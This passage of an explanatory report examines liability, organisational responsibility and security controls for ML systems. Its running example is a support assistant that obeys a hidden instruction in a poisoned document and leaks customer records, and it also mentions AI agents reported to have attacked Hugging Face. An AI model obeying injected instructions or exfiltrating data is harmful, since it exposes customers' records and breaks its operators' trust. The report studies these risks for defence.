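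Some lawyers think the lack of a standard matters less than it seems. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Anat Lior, who argues that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* similarly proposes that if a foundation model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, a jury should hear the case without further proof of carelessness.

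The inference is harder after an attack. A car that runs a red light on an empty road has failed at an ordinary task, but an assistant that follows a cleverly hidden instruction may have had good defences and faced an unusually skilled attacker. The court would want to know how hard the attack was, but incident reports often omit this.

### Does the attacker's crime excuse the company?

Even a careless company may argue that the attacker caused the loss, breaking the legal chain of causation between the company's conduct and the harm. Qi and colleagues compare two companies under US law. One released a model without guardrails, and the model's failure hurt somebody, so the company could be liable. The other followed best practice, but users bypassed its guardrails and used the model for harm, which might sever the company's causal link to that harm.

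Our leak differs from the second example, where users turned a model against outsiders. Our attacker turned the assistant against the firm's own customers, and the firm was responsible for keeping intruders away from their records. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a crime does not excuse a careless party if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless. The Pennsylvania court reasoned similarly about the hackers in *Dittman*. The firm therefore has a weak argument that the attacker broke the chain of causation. The provider has a stronger argument because it sold a general-purpose model and didn't choose which records to connect to it.

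*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, works through the same problem in more detail. It is a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology. The statement isn't law, but English judges have adopted some of the group's earlier statements, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

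Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) says the UKJT statement compares AI developers and deployers to a knife manufacturer, who is not usually liable when a criminal uses the knife. They are similarly unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of their system, unless the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for them to be liable.

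The knife is a good comparison for a model that helps a criminal write malicious software. It fits the poisoned document less well, because the assistant was guarding something when the attacker misused it. A closer comparison might be a locksmith whose lock opens for anyone who asks. The statement's exceptions could allow liability in such a case, and A&O Shearman adds that a party may be liable for someone else's misuse if it created the "source of danger" that made the misuse possible.

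According to the statement, however, developers or deployers are highly likely to be liable for harm from an AI's autonomous acts unless those acts were unforeseeable. Our leak was both misuse, since a criminal wrote the instruction, and an autonomous act, since the assistant then searched the records and sent them without asking anyone. A court would tend to excuse the companies if it saw the leak as misuse, and to hold them liable if it saw it as an autonomous act.

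England also differs from the EU on strict liability (liability without fault). Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that English strict liability for defective products is probably relevant only where AI is part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing whether to extend this liability to software.

Court decisions on AI have so far dealt mostly with harm other than losses from attacks. The first large group of American tort suits over foundation models, listed by Ramakrishnan, includes claims that chatbots drove people to suicide. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable after its support chatbot gave a passenger false information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. That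 decision makes it harder for a deployer to deny responsibility for its assistant, but the chatbot's error did not involve an attacker.

A Californian lawsuit is more closely related to security. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, a non-profit has sued OpenAI over a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hundreds of AI agents carried out the attack, and OpenAI allegedly failed to control them. Because the agents were the attackers, even a clear ruling may not settle what a company owes when someone attacks its model.

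### Caps, indemnities and disclaimers

The contract usually matters more than tort law in settling liability between the firm and its suppliers. The taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating losses in an AI supply chain. They do this mainly through four kinds of term. A cap sets the most that a supplier will pay. An exclusion removes certain losses from any claim, often "indirect" ones such as lost business. In a disclaimer, the supplier denies having promised a particular quality, such as resistance to attack. An indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses, sometimes without proof of fault.

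Software contracts often cap the provider's liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. If the firm pays $5,000 a month, the cap is $60,000, so the firm bears at least $440,000 of a $500,000 loss. A shop that pays $300 a month could recover no more than $3,600.

The value of a higher cap depends on how losses vary. As in the earlier database example, suppose that every leak costs $200,000 directly and that 60% of leaks cost a further $500,000 in lawsuits and lost customers. Each leak then costs either $200,000 or $700,000, and the average is $500,000. The table assumes that the provider is liable and can pay, and that the exclusion covers all of the further $500,000.

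| Provider's terms | Firm keeps after a $200,000 leak | Firm keeps after a $700,000 leak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $200,000 | $700,000 | $500,000 |
| Cap of $60,000 | $140,000 | $640,000 | $440,000 |
| Cap of $600,000, excluding indirect losses | $0 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Cap of $600,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Unlimited indemnity | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With the $600,000 cap, the firm would lose $100,000 in six leaks out of ten, or $500,000 if the contract also excluded indirect losses. A manager who compared the cap with the average loss would wrongly conclude that the firm was fully protected.

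The firm also has to show that the provider broke a promise. If it has a one-in-three chance of showing this, the $60,000 cap is worth $20,000 on average before legal costs, and the firm should enter $480,000 as its share of the loss. Disclaimers reduce that chance, and so does the difficulty of showing which of the model, the integrator's design or the firm's own settings let the instruction through. The best-known indemnities from AI companies cover copyright claims over a model's output, so they wouldn't help with a leak.

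A supplier's terms can leave a customer with the entire financial loss. JPMorgan, for example, makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The new EU rules would not change that, because they cover harm to people, not lost money.

Providers have a reasonable case for capping their liability. If one attack worked against 1,000 customers at once and each lost $500,000, a provider with unlimited liability would owe $500 million. With a cap of $60,000 per customer, it would owe $60 million. A promise of unlimited liability would be worth less than it appears if the provider couldn't pay $500 million, and a provider that meant to keep the promise would have to charge for it.

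Deployers are in the weakest position because their customers can claim whatever the law allows, while the provider's cap limits what the deployer can recover. If the 10,000 customers won $100 each, the firm's loss would rise from $500,000 to $1.5 million, but the provider would still owe at most $60,000. English law allows a party that has paid damages to seek a contribution from others who share liability. A&O Shearman gives the example of a hospital trust that pays a patient for a fault in a diagnostic tool and then claims against the tool's developer. However, a low cap in the firm's contract may limit this kind of claim too.

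### Proposals for changing the rules

Strict liability would make a provider pay for losses from attacks however careful it had been. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* gives the economic argument for making AI companies bear more of the harm they cause, which is that companies will cause too much harm to others if they don't have to pay for it.

A cap on liability can greatly reduce what a provider spends on security. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, each with a 2% chance a year of losing $500,000. Expected losses are $10 million a year, and a safeguard costing the provider $2 million a year would halve them. A provider liable for the full losses would buy the safeguard, because it would save $5 million. If liability is capped at $60,000 per customer, the provider's expected liability is at most $1.2 million a year and the safeguard saves it at most $600,000,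 so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard unless customers demand it.

Strict liability can weaken the customer's incentives in the same way. Suppose each firm could also halve its risk by spending $1,000 a year to restrict which records the assistant can read. A firm that bears its own losses would save $5,000 a year in expected losses, but one that can pass every loss to the provider would save nothing. A good rule would have to reduce the payment to firms that neglect such precautions, so courts would again have to judge whether a firm had been careless.

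Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, partly because it takes better account of the benefits that risky activities bring to other people. He also warns that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This problem is especially important for attacks, because a provider that tests its model and records a weakness creates evidence against itself. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from AI agents. Under negligence, people harmed by an agent would receive nothing if the company had taken reasonable care.

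Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, suggests the narrower change of treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American courts generally impose strict liability for such defects, so a provider might have to pay if an attacker had poisoned its training data. The proposal would not cover our leak, because the assistant retrieved the poisoned document long after training.

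A safe harbour takes the opposite approach by protecting companies that follow an agreed standard. Ohio has offered one for ordinary data breaches since 2018, giving businesses a defence against tort claims if their security programme conforms to a recognised framework. For AI, MultiState reports that some states offer similar protection to companies that follow practices such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, while others propose making developers and deployers jointly liable. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a version in which companies earn immunity through measures such as outside audits and published disclosures.

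A safe harbour would let the firm pay a known compliance cost instead of risking an unpredictable court judgment. It would also encourage companies to adopt safeguards before courts have worked out a standard of care. But if the required safeguards stop few attacks, customers give up their right to compensation for little protection. In our example, the 10,000 people whose records the firm lost would bear up to $1 million in losses that they could otherwise have claimed from it. The case for a safe harbour depends on whether the standard reduces risk, and attackers may find ways round it faster than a legislature can revise it.

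Letting providers and customers settle liability by contract avoids having to choose one rule for every system. In the example, the provider's safeguard would benefit each of the 1,000 customers by $5,000 a year and cost $2,000 per customer, so they should be willing to pay for it through higher fees. This works only if customers can check that the safeguard exists and does what the provider promises, and most can't inspect the provider's systems closely enough to do that. The people whose records are at stake also have no part in the negotiation.

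Haykel also considers a scheme that compensates victims regardless of who was at fault. This would suit attacks on models especially well, because nobody would have to establish whether a leak came from an attacker's instruction or an ordinary mistake. Someone would still have to fund it, and one attack on a widely used model could produce thousands of claims in a week.

Political interest in liability grew in the second half of 2026, mostly because of attacks by AI agents. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, while centre-right members argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, said in an interview that current law does not fully protect people or European businesses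 when AI companies' experiments cause harm (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

Senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when somebody misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Our firm uses such a model. Depending on how Congress defines "misuse", a law aimed at companies whose agents break into other people's systems could also apply to a business whose assistant followed malicious instructions in a document.

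## Who is responsible for the risk, inside and between organisations?

The law determines who pays after an attack. Before an attack, someone has to estimate the risk to the support assistant, choose its safeguards and be ready to switch it off. Several of the firm's departments each have part of the knowledge needed for these tasks, and the model's provider has some of the rest.

### Three departments and one estimate

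The data scientists, or whoever builds and tests the assistant, know how the model behaves. Security staff know attackers and the firm's network. Legal and risk staff usually keep the risk register, which lists each of the firm's risks with an owner and a planned response, and they have a say in the budget.

| Department | What it can supply | What the firm lacks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | How often the assistant obeys hidden instructions, and which records it can reach | A success rate for attacks on this system |
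| Security staff | How many attempts to expect, and what the firm's other defences would stop | A frequency to go with the test results |
| Legal and risk staff | The cost of a leak, the terms of contracts and insurance, and money for controls | A loss in dollars, and the means to reduce it |

Suppose everyone agrees that the firm will face five serious attempts a year and that a leak would cost $500,000. The data scientists have found that the assistant follows 2% of hidden instructions, but they don't know that the firm's network rules would stop half of the resulting leaks. The security staff know about the rules but haven't seen the test results, so they reuse the 0.5% success rate from the customer database.

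| Who makes the estimate | Chance that an attempt causes a loss | Expected annual loss | Saving from a filter that halves losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff alone | 0.5% | $12,500 | $6,250 |
| Data scientists alone | 2% | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Both together | 1% | $25,000 | $12,500 |

The security staff would turn down the filter at $8,000 a year, even though it would be worth buying at that price, and the data scientists would buy it at $20,000 a year, which is more than it is worth.

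Real firms often divide the work further. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists eight groups, from data engineers to compliance officers, that may share responsibility for defences. Job titles don't always show who does what. In the semiconductor companies described in *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), people often filled several roles at once, and responsibilities overlapped most in data handling, pipeline development and deployment. The study covered engineering, not security, but an attacker who wanted to poison a model would target the same data and pipelines.

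### Interviews and surveys before 2025

Older evidence shows that model developers and security staff knew little of each other's work. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed the heads of model development and security at 28 organisations. At some, one person did both jobs. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on ML, and only six, all large or governmental, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools (the paper elsewhere gives this figure as 25 of 28).

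Many security analysts assumed that popular ML libraries such as TensorFlow already resisted these attacks, because large companies had published the libraries. One ML engineer wanted to know the worst possible outcome if somebody fooled the system, a question about loss magnitude that risk staff could have helped answer. Ten organisations bought ML as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms". Most of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, so others were probably even less prepared.

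Published research didn't fill the gap because it often studied systems unlike those in use. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what access outsiders had to their systems and compared the answers with the access assumed in papers on attacks.

| Condition | In attack research | Among the practitioners |
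|---|---|---|
| Share of training data the attacker alters | 10% to 30% in 13 of 16 poisoning papers | At most about 11% took that share of their data from public sources |
| Queries needed to copy a model | 100 to 100,000 in 25 of 40 papers | 12% set a limit in that range, 37% allowed no queries and 16% allowed unlimited queries |
| Evasion by an attacker who can inspect the model | A common assumption | Possible for 4% of systems |
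| Evasion by an attacker who sees only its answers | Also studied | Possible for 35% of systems |

An analyst who put a 90% success rate from one of these papers into a FAIR calculation could badly overstate susceptibility, since most outsiders couldn't meet the paper's conditions. But the conditions for copying a model were realistic for the 16% of systems with unlimited queries. Only somebody who knows the system can tell which case applies. The survey is less informative about firms like ours, because Grosse and colleagues did not send it to people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT.

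Suppliers can also withhold information that no department in the customer's organisation has. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people, most of them at five companies working on safety-critical systems such as driver assistance. Four described the model as a black box. One could not tell whether an error came from the model's classification, its planning or its execution, and blamed a supplier that kept the details secret to protect its intellectual property. The interviews were about safety monitoring, but an investigator trying to tell an attack from an ordinary error would need the same details.

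Assigning responsibility for cyber risk to AI did not guarantee that the risk received much attention. For the Leiden University master's thesis *Cyber Risk Challenges for AI*, Mol (2023) interviewed five people in the Dutch financial sector in late 2022. Their organisations gave the risk function and the chief information security officer (CISO) the main responsibility for this risk, while business units carried out day-to-day controls. Most handled AI within their general IT risk process, and they worried more about bias and explainability than about attacks. One interviewee said that development teams paid no special attention to these risks because their platform had built-in controls such as code scanning. Such scans look for flaws in software and would not reveal a poisoned dataset.

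The interviewees had some reason to be relaxed, since their systems were simple and mostly did low-risk work. But one needed more pressure from regulators before senior managers would provide a budget, and Mol also heard that the lack of figures on threats made it hard to weigh costs against benefits. A firm can get stuck this way, because it needs data to justify the spending but has to spend money to collect the data.

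### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Security teams have since taken on more of the work. In a summer 2025 survey of 300 IT and security professionals, security teams led the protection of AI in 53% of organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025). Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* reports that decisions about deploying AI remained spread across AI teams, IT departments and mixed groups. The people who protect an AI assistant may therefore have little say in what it can do.

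Other surveys seem to contradict the 53%. Security Magazine describes one by the company Acuvity in which chief information officers led AI security in 29% of firms and CISOs in 14.5%. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) covers more than 3,400 professionals in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy. When asked who was ultimately responsible for AI, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the CISO. Another 20% didn't know.

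The surveys asked different questions, so all three results could be right. Security staff may do the daily work while somebody more senior is accountable for the result. That arrangement is common in business, but it works only if the senior person learns what the security staff know. In the ISACA poll, 43% of respondents were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators.

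Security teams' priorities may also have changed. In 2020, ten of the 28 organisations chose poisoning as the attack that would affect them most. In the 2025 survey, 52% of respondents named data exposure as their top concern and only 10% named data poisoning. The Cloud Security Alliance treats this ranking as neglect of threats specific to AI, but it may be sensible for a firm that rents its model, because the firm doesn't train the model and an attacker wants its customer records.

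Smaller businesses often have no separate departments to bring together. The UK's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that 24% of these had practices for managing its cyber risks. The share may be higher among firms already using AI, since those only considering it have fewer such risks to manage. Only 15% of all businesses reviewed the cyber risks of their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large ones, so many small firms that rent a model probably never ask how its provider protects it.

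Legal knowledge doesn't always reach the people who need it. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), one security practitioner in the EU was convinced that no regulations existed for language models in security work, while another thought regulations could stop such projects. These views conflict, and a firm's lawyers should be able to correct at least one of them.

### Provider or deployer?

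The division of responsibility between companies is more contentious. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for each of 24 risks, and how vulnerable each actor was. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 103 of them said they had expertise in AI security weaknesses.

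For nearly every risk, the median expert held governance bodies, such as regulators, and developers of general-purpose models highly or primarily responsible. Experts rated users and the affected public high on vulnerability and low to moderate on responsibility. Infrastructure providers, such as cloud companies, mostly seemed well insulated from the risks, but security weaknesses were among the few exceptions.

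Some experts objected to the majority view on security. One wrote that the weakness "is in the AI system", not in the model, so deployers had to manage it, and added that it is hard to hold even makers of ordinary software responsible for its flaws. Another argued that only outside safeguards can protect a language model, because it processes instructions from an administrator and from a user in the same way, and that these safeguards also make errors. A third disputed the panel's rating of users as highly vulnerable to attacks, arguing that users often suffer the consequences but attackers target developers and deployers.

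The first objection is persuasive for our leak, but the provider is still partly responsible. The provider influences how often the model follows a hidden instruction, and the firm decides how many records the assistant can reach. Each can reduce the risk without waiting for the other. If the provider halved that frequency and the firm halved the number of records, the expected loss would fall by about three-quarters, assuming that costs rise in proportion to the number of records.

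The study can't show how the experts would have divided these tasks, because Saeri and colleagues asked for a single rating that combined who ought to act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm. They describe the disagreement about responsibility as largely one of values, which more data would not settle. The panel also leaned towards researchers, and only 39 of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer worked for companies. The ratings therefore reflect how researchers would assign responsibility more than what providers and deployers have agreed to do.

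### A named risk owner

The simplest remedy inside the firm is to put one person in charge of the risk. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026) recommends this, with input from security, legal, risk, privacy and business teams. That person would collect the estimates, settle disagreements between departments and decide when to stop the assistant.

The last of these powers, disconnecting the assistant, could save the most money. If a leak of 10,000 records costs $500,000, each record costs $50 on average. An attacker who takes 500 records an hour adds about $25,000 to the loss for every hour staff spend looking for someone authorised to disconnect the assistant. The actual saving would be smaller, because some legal and investigation costs don't depend on the number of records. Few firms seem ready to make that decision quickly. In the ISACA poll, 12% of respondents reported a documented and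 regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI, and 56% didn't know how long a shutdown would take, though some of them were probably auditors or privacy specialists who wouldn't be expected to know.

*SecMLOps* (2026) proposes giving security duties to every role in an ML project, from the business manager who sets policy to the engineers who automate deployment. This gives tasks to the people who understand them, but somebody still has to notice when two roles each expect the other to act.

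The evidence that better governance reduces losses is weak. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 46% of organisations with comprehensive AI policies reported early adoption of AI agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines. These figures don't show whether attackers succeeded less often. Well-funded organisations may be more likely to have both policies and agents. Google, which sells AI services, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

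### Joint threat modelling

In threat modelling, a team works out how an attacker could misuse a system and what to do about it. For the support assistant, the data scientists would trace the path of a customer's document from the web form to the model and on to the records. The security staff would mark where an attacker could interfere and which defences are already in place. The risk staff would estimate what a successful attack would cost. The three departments would finish with one scenario that has a frequency, a success rate and a cost, and a list of the numbers nobody could supply.

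Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that ML developers can help assess the impact of an attack through threat modelling, while an independent security team can help assess its likelihood by staging attacks. Practitioners in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) also favoured joint exercises with security teams, hiring people to attack the system, and training ML engineers. Training alone may achieve little. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues found no link between practitioners' knowledge of AI security and how much access their systems gave to outsiders.

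The most encouraging evidence for joint work comes from ordinary software. In 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new products for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known flaws. This effort grew into its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for building safer software. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, report that the number of known vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of its database software. Much else changed between those versions, and fewer flaws don't necessarily mean smaller losses. Developers could also correct the faulty code, which they often can't do for a weakness in a trained model. The figures are a good reason to try joint work on ML systems, but they don't justify entering a 45% reduction in the firm's calculation.

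### Shared-responsibility tables

Cloud companies such as Amazon publish tables that divide security tasks between themselves and their customers. The cloud company typically protects the buildings and machines, and the customer decides who may log in. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts cloud companies with AI developers, who often leave security to vague instructions in a prompt or to users who can't fully assess the risks.

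A table for the support assistant would need to divide information as well as tasks, because the firm's estimate depends on things only the provider knows. It might look like this:

| Task | Provider | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Resist hidden instructions | Trains the model and reports how often attacks succeed on each version | Tests the model again with its own documents and tools |
| Change the model | Gives notice and keeps the old version available for a time | Repeats its tests before switching |
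| Limit access to records | Explains what permissions the service supports | Lets the assistant read only the current customer's orders |
| Investigate a leak | Hands over its logs within an agreed time | Keeps transcripts and records of every database search |
| Stop an attack | Warns customers when an attack on the model is spreading | Disconnects the assistant |

The first row is the hardest to agree on because both companies have work to do, and after a leak each could say that the other's part had failed. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, it can end up held by none of them. Marking this row only as "shared" would invite that result. Naming a separate duty for each company makes it easier to see who neglected one, although a liability cap in the contract may still determine who pays.

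A provider may refuse to reveal success rates that would help attackers or competitors, and a small customer has little power to insist. The case for such tables also rests on reasoning and on their use in cloud computing, not on measured reductions in losses from attacks on models. The firm can at least test its own table before it needs it, by staging a leak with invented customer records and timing how long its staff take to disconnect the assistant and how long the provider takes to send the logs.

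## Which controls protect ML systems, and how much do they reduce risk?

Somebody has to decide which controls for the support assistant are worth paying for, however the firm and its provider divide the work of protecting it. The decision depends on how much each control reduces the frequency or cost of losses. Standards bodies have published or drafted several lists of controls for AI since 2025, but these lists don't show how much each control helps. Researchers have measured some defences in laboratories, but their results are easy to misread.

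### What ordinary controls cover

Most organisations choose their controls from a general catalogue. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for running an information security programme, lists 93 controls in its 2022 edition, and auditors can certify a company against it. NIST's SP 800-53 contains more than a thousand controls and refinements. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies also use it.

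Both catalogues apply to much of an ML system. The support assistant runs on servers that need updates, and staff manage it through accounts that need strong logins. Stealing the model's weights means copying a file, so encryption and access rules protect them as they would any other file. Keeping intruders out of the training data also prevents some poisoning.

These controls can confirm that nobody has altered the model since its release, but not whether the model will reveal another customer's order when a document it reads contains an instruction to do so.

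Patching is one control. In the same week, researchers might find a flaw in the firm's database software and a kind of hidden instruction that makes the assistant reveal orders.

| Step | Flaw in the database software | Weakness in the model's learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Developers trace it to particular lines of code | Developers may never learn which training examples or parameters produced it |
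| Fix it | They correct the lines | They train the model further or put a filter in front of it |
| Check the fix | The input that triggered the flaw now fails every time | The same input fails more often, but reworded versions may still work |
| Check for side effects | They test the functions that use those lines | Further training can change any answer, so they repeat all their tests |
| Confirm installation | A scanner reads the version number on each server | The version number identifies the model but not how well it resists the attack |

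Installing a sound patch reduces the firm's susceptibility to that database flaw to zero. Further training might reduce the hidden instruction's success rate from 30% to 5%, but the firm wouldn't know how long the 5% would last. NIST (2026) warns in a draft outline that even minor configuration changes can significantly alter how a predictive model behaves, and suggests scanning for vulnerabilities when a system goes live and again after any significant change to the model. Such a scan can find an outdated library, but no scanner has a complete list of the sentences that will fool a language model.

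### The claim about 92% of incidents

One analysis suggests that standard cyber controls do little to reduce harm from AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) describes how Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to give insurance underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. For each one, she asked whether a standard cyber control, if already in place, would have interrupted or materially reduced the harm. In 329 cases (92%), she found no standard control that would have done so. In the other 28, standard controls would have helped partly but would not have fully prevented the harm.

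The figure doesn't measure how well these controls work against attacks on models. Kenneally drew on sources such as the AI Incident Database, which mixes attacks with errors and other harms. One of her examples is a fabricated legal citation, which a second login step isn't designed to prevent. If 40 of the 357 incidents were attacks on models, the 28 cases where ordinary controls helped could make up 70% of those attacks or none of them. The 32 incidents that Grosse and colleagues collected suggest that ordinary controls could help more often than the figure indicates, since many began with a failure of ordinary good practice.

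The 92% therefore doesn't belong in the firm's calculation. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy Without Control* gives an unrelated 92%, taken from IBM's 2026 report on data breaches, as a share of the organisations that had suffered an AI-related breach.

Kenneally's reasoning is more useful than her percentage. A login check confirms who is making a request, but not that an authorised AI system's decision is accurate or within its authority. This applies to prompt injection too. When a hidden instruction makes the assistant look up a stranger's order, the assistant uses its own valid account, so the database processes the lookup as a normal request.

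### Catalogues written for AI

Five sets of guidance try to fill this gap, and they were at very different stages in late 2026.

| Catalogue | Status | Who can be audited against it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft from December 2025, with comments under review | Nobody, since it is a voluntary guide and still a draft |
| NIST control overlays | Outline of one volume from January 2026, with the full series due in 2027 | Nobody yet |
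| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard, adopted in December 2025 | Developers, operators and holders of data, once an agreed assessment method exists |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published in October 2026 | Nobody, since it gives guidance instead of requirements |
| OWASP's lists | Two top-ten lists in use, and a third still in incubation in May 2026 | Nobody, since they are lists of risks |

ETSI's standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is the most developed of the five. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard. Our firm would count as a "system operator" and would have to test the assistant before launch, log what the system and its users do, and give the assistant only the permissions it needs on other systems. A provider that offers its model over the internet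 would have to limit attacks through that connection, for example by capping how fast a customer can send queries.

ETSI accepts that some weaknesses will have no fix. Developers must supply security patches "where possible" and have a plan for when they can't. They must also tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators must pass the information on to users. Developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so they must record where public training data came from. They should also keep each page's address and collection time so that they can check later whether a reported attack reached their model.

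Auditors distinguish "shall", which marks a requirement, from "should", which marks a recommendation. Developers are required to test a system before they release it, but are only advised to share the findings with operators. A provider could therefore meet every requirement without telling our firm how often hidden instructions succeed, which is the number the firm most needs.

Another provision requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but doesn't specify how strong an attack they must withstand, or how often. Two auditors would agree on whether a query limit exists, but they could disagree about whether an assistant that resists 98% of hidden instructions meets this requirement. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after operators apply controls.

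The auditors would also need an agreed method. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the assessment procedure for the new standard was still in development in January 2026. That month, ETSI (2026) launched a separate specification for assessing AI systems continuously and automatically, arguing that a one-time audit is not enough for a system that keeps changing. Continuous assessment would suit our firm, because its provider can replace the model the day after an audit. A private audit scheme for AI agents, AIUC-1, already exists and is linked to insurance.

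NIST is working on two documents. One, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), adapts the agency's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes for an organisation to aim for, and the profile will suggest which to put first. Only one of the profile's three focus areas concerns the security of AI systems. The other two cover using AI for cyber defence and protecting against attacks made with AI.

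Participants at a workshop in January 2026 discussed the draft Cyber AI Profile. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists topics including whether the profile can stay stable over time and the need for consistent terms. In November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026 directed US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

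The control overlays should be more practical, because each one selects controls from SP 800-53 and explains how to apply them to a type of AI. The only outline so far covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. It details eleven controls, five of which NIST assumes an organisation already has in place. None of the entries changes what the control requires. Ten add only explanation, and the one on vulnerability scanning also includes advice on when to scan.

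That may be the right approach if the old controls mostly need translating. For least privilege, the rule that people and programs should have only the access their work requires, NIST suggests giving each training process and monitoring agent its own identity, limited to particular datasets. This advice is clear and easy to check. NIST's advice on detecting unauthorised commands is weaker. It suggests examining incoming data for commands, much as security tools look for malicious database queries. Software can recognise a database query because it follows a strict grammar, but an instruction to a language model can be any sentence in any language. The comparison works better for a predictive system's sensor readings than for our assistant.

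The firm will have to wait for the volume on generative AI. NIST planned to release drafts of the overview and the volume on predictive AI by the end of June 2026, but in late October its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered the January outline. NIST has asked reviewers whether SP 800-53 lacks any controls that AI needs, so the final version may contain new ones.

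The newest of the five is the international standard that ISO/IEC (2026) published on 14 October. It covers security threats specific to AI, for organisations of any size that develop or use it. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a consultancy's guide, the standard spends about a page on each of at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, describing the attack, its possible consequences and ways to detect and mitigate it. IsecT notes that the standard largely leaves out accidents such as design flaws and bugs. This narrows its scope but keeps attacks separate from errors.

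OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes short lists of the most important risks. In their study of insurance, Leung and colleagues used OWASP's top-ten lists for language model applications and for AI agents, along with an unfinished list on agent skills (add-ons that teach an agent a new task). The lists give developers and insurers shared names for threats.

Neither ETSI's standard nor NIST's outline gives a figure for how much any control reduces losses. For ordinary IT, the Israeli survey of basic precautions provides some evidence. An equivalent study of AI controls would need reliable counts of attacks on many firms, some with the controls and some without, and almost none of those data exist.

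### Certified robustness

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a defence works. A classifier *f*, such as a program that sorts images, is certifiably robust at an input *x* if

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every change *δ* no larger than *r*

The radius *r* is the largest change that the proof covers. No attacker can alter the answer with a change within that radius, whatever method or computing power they use.

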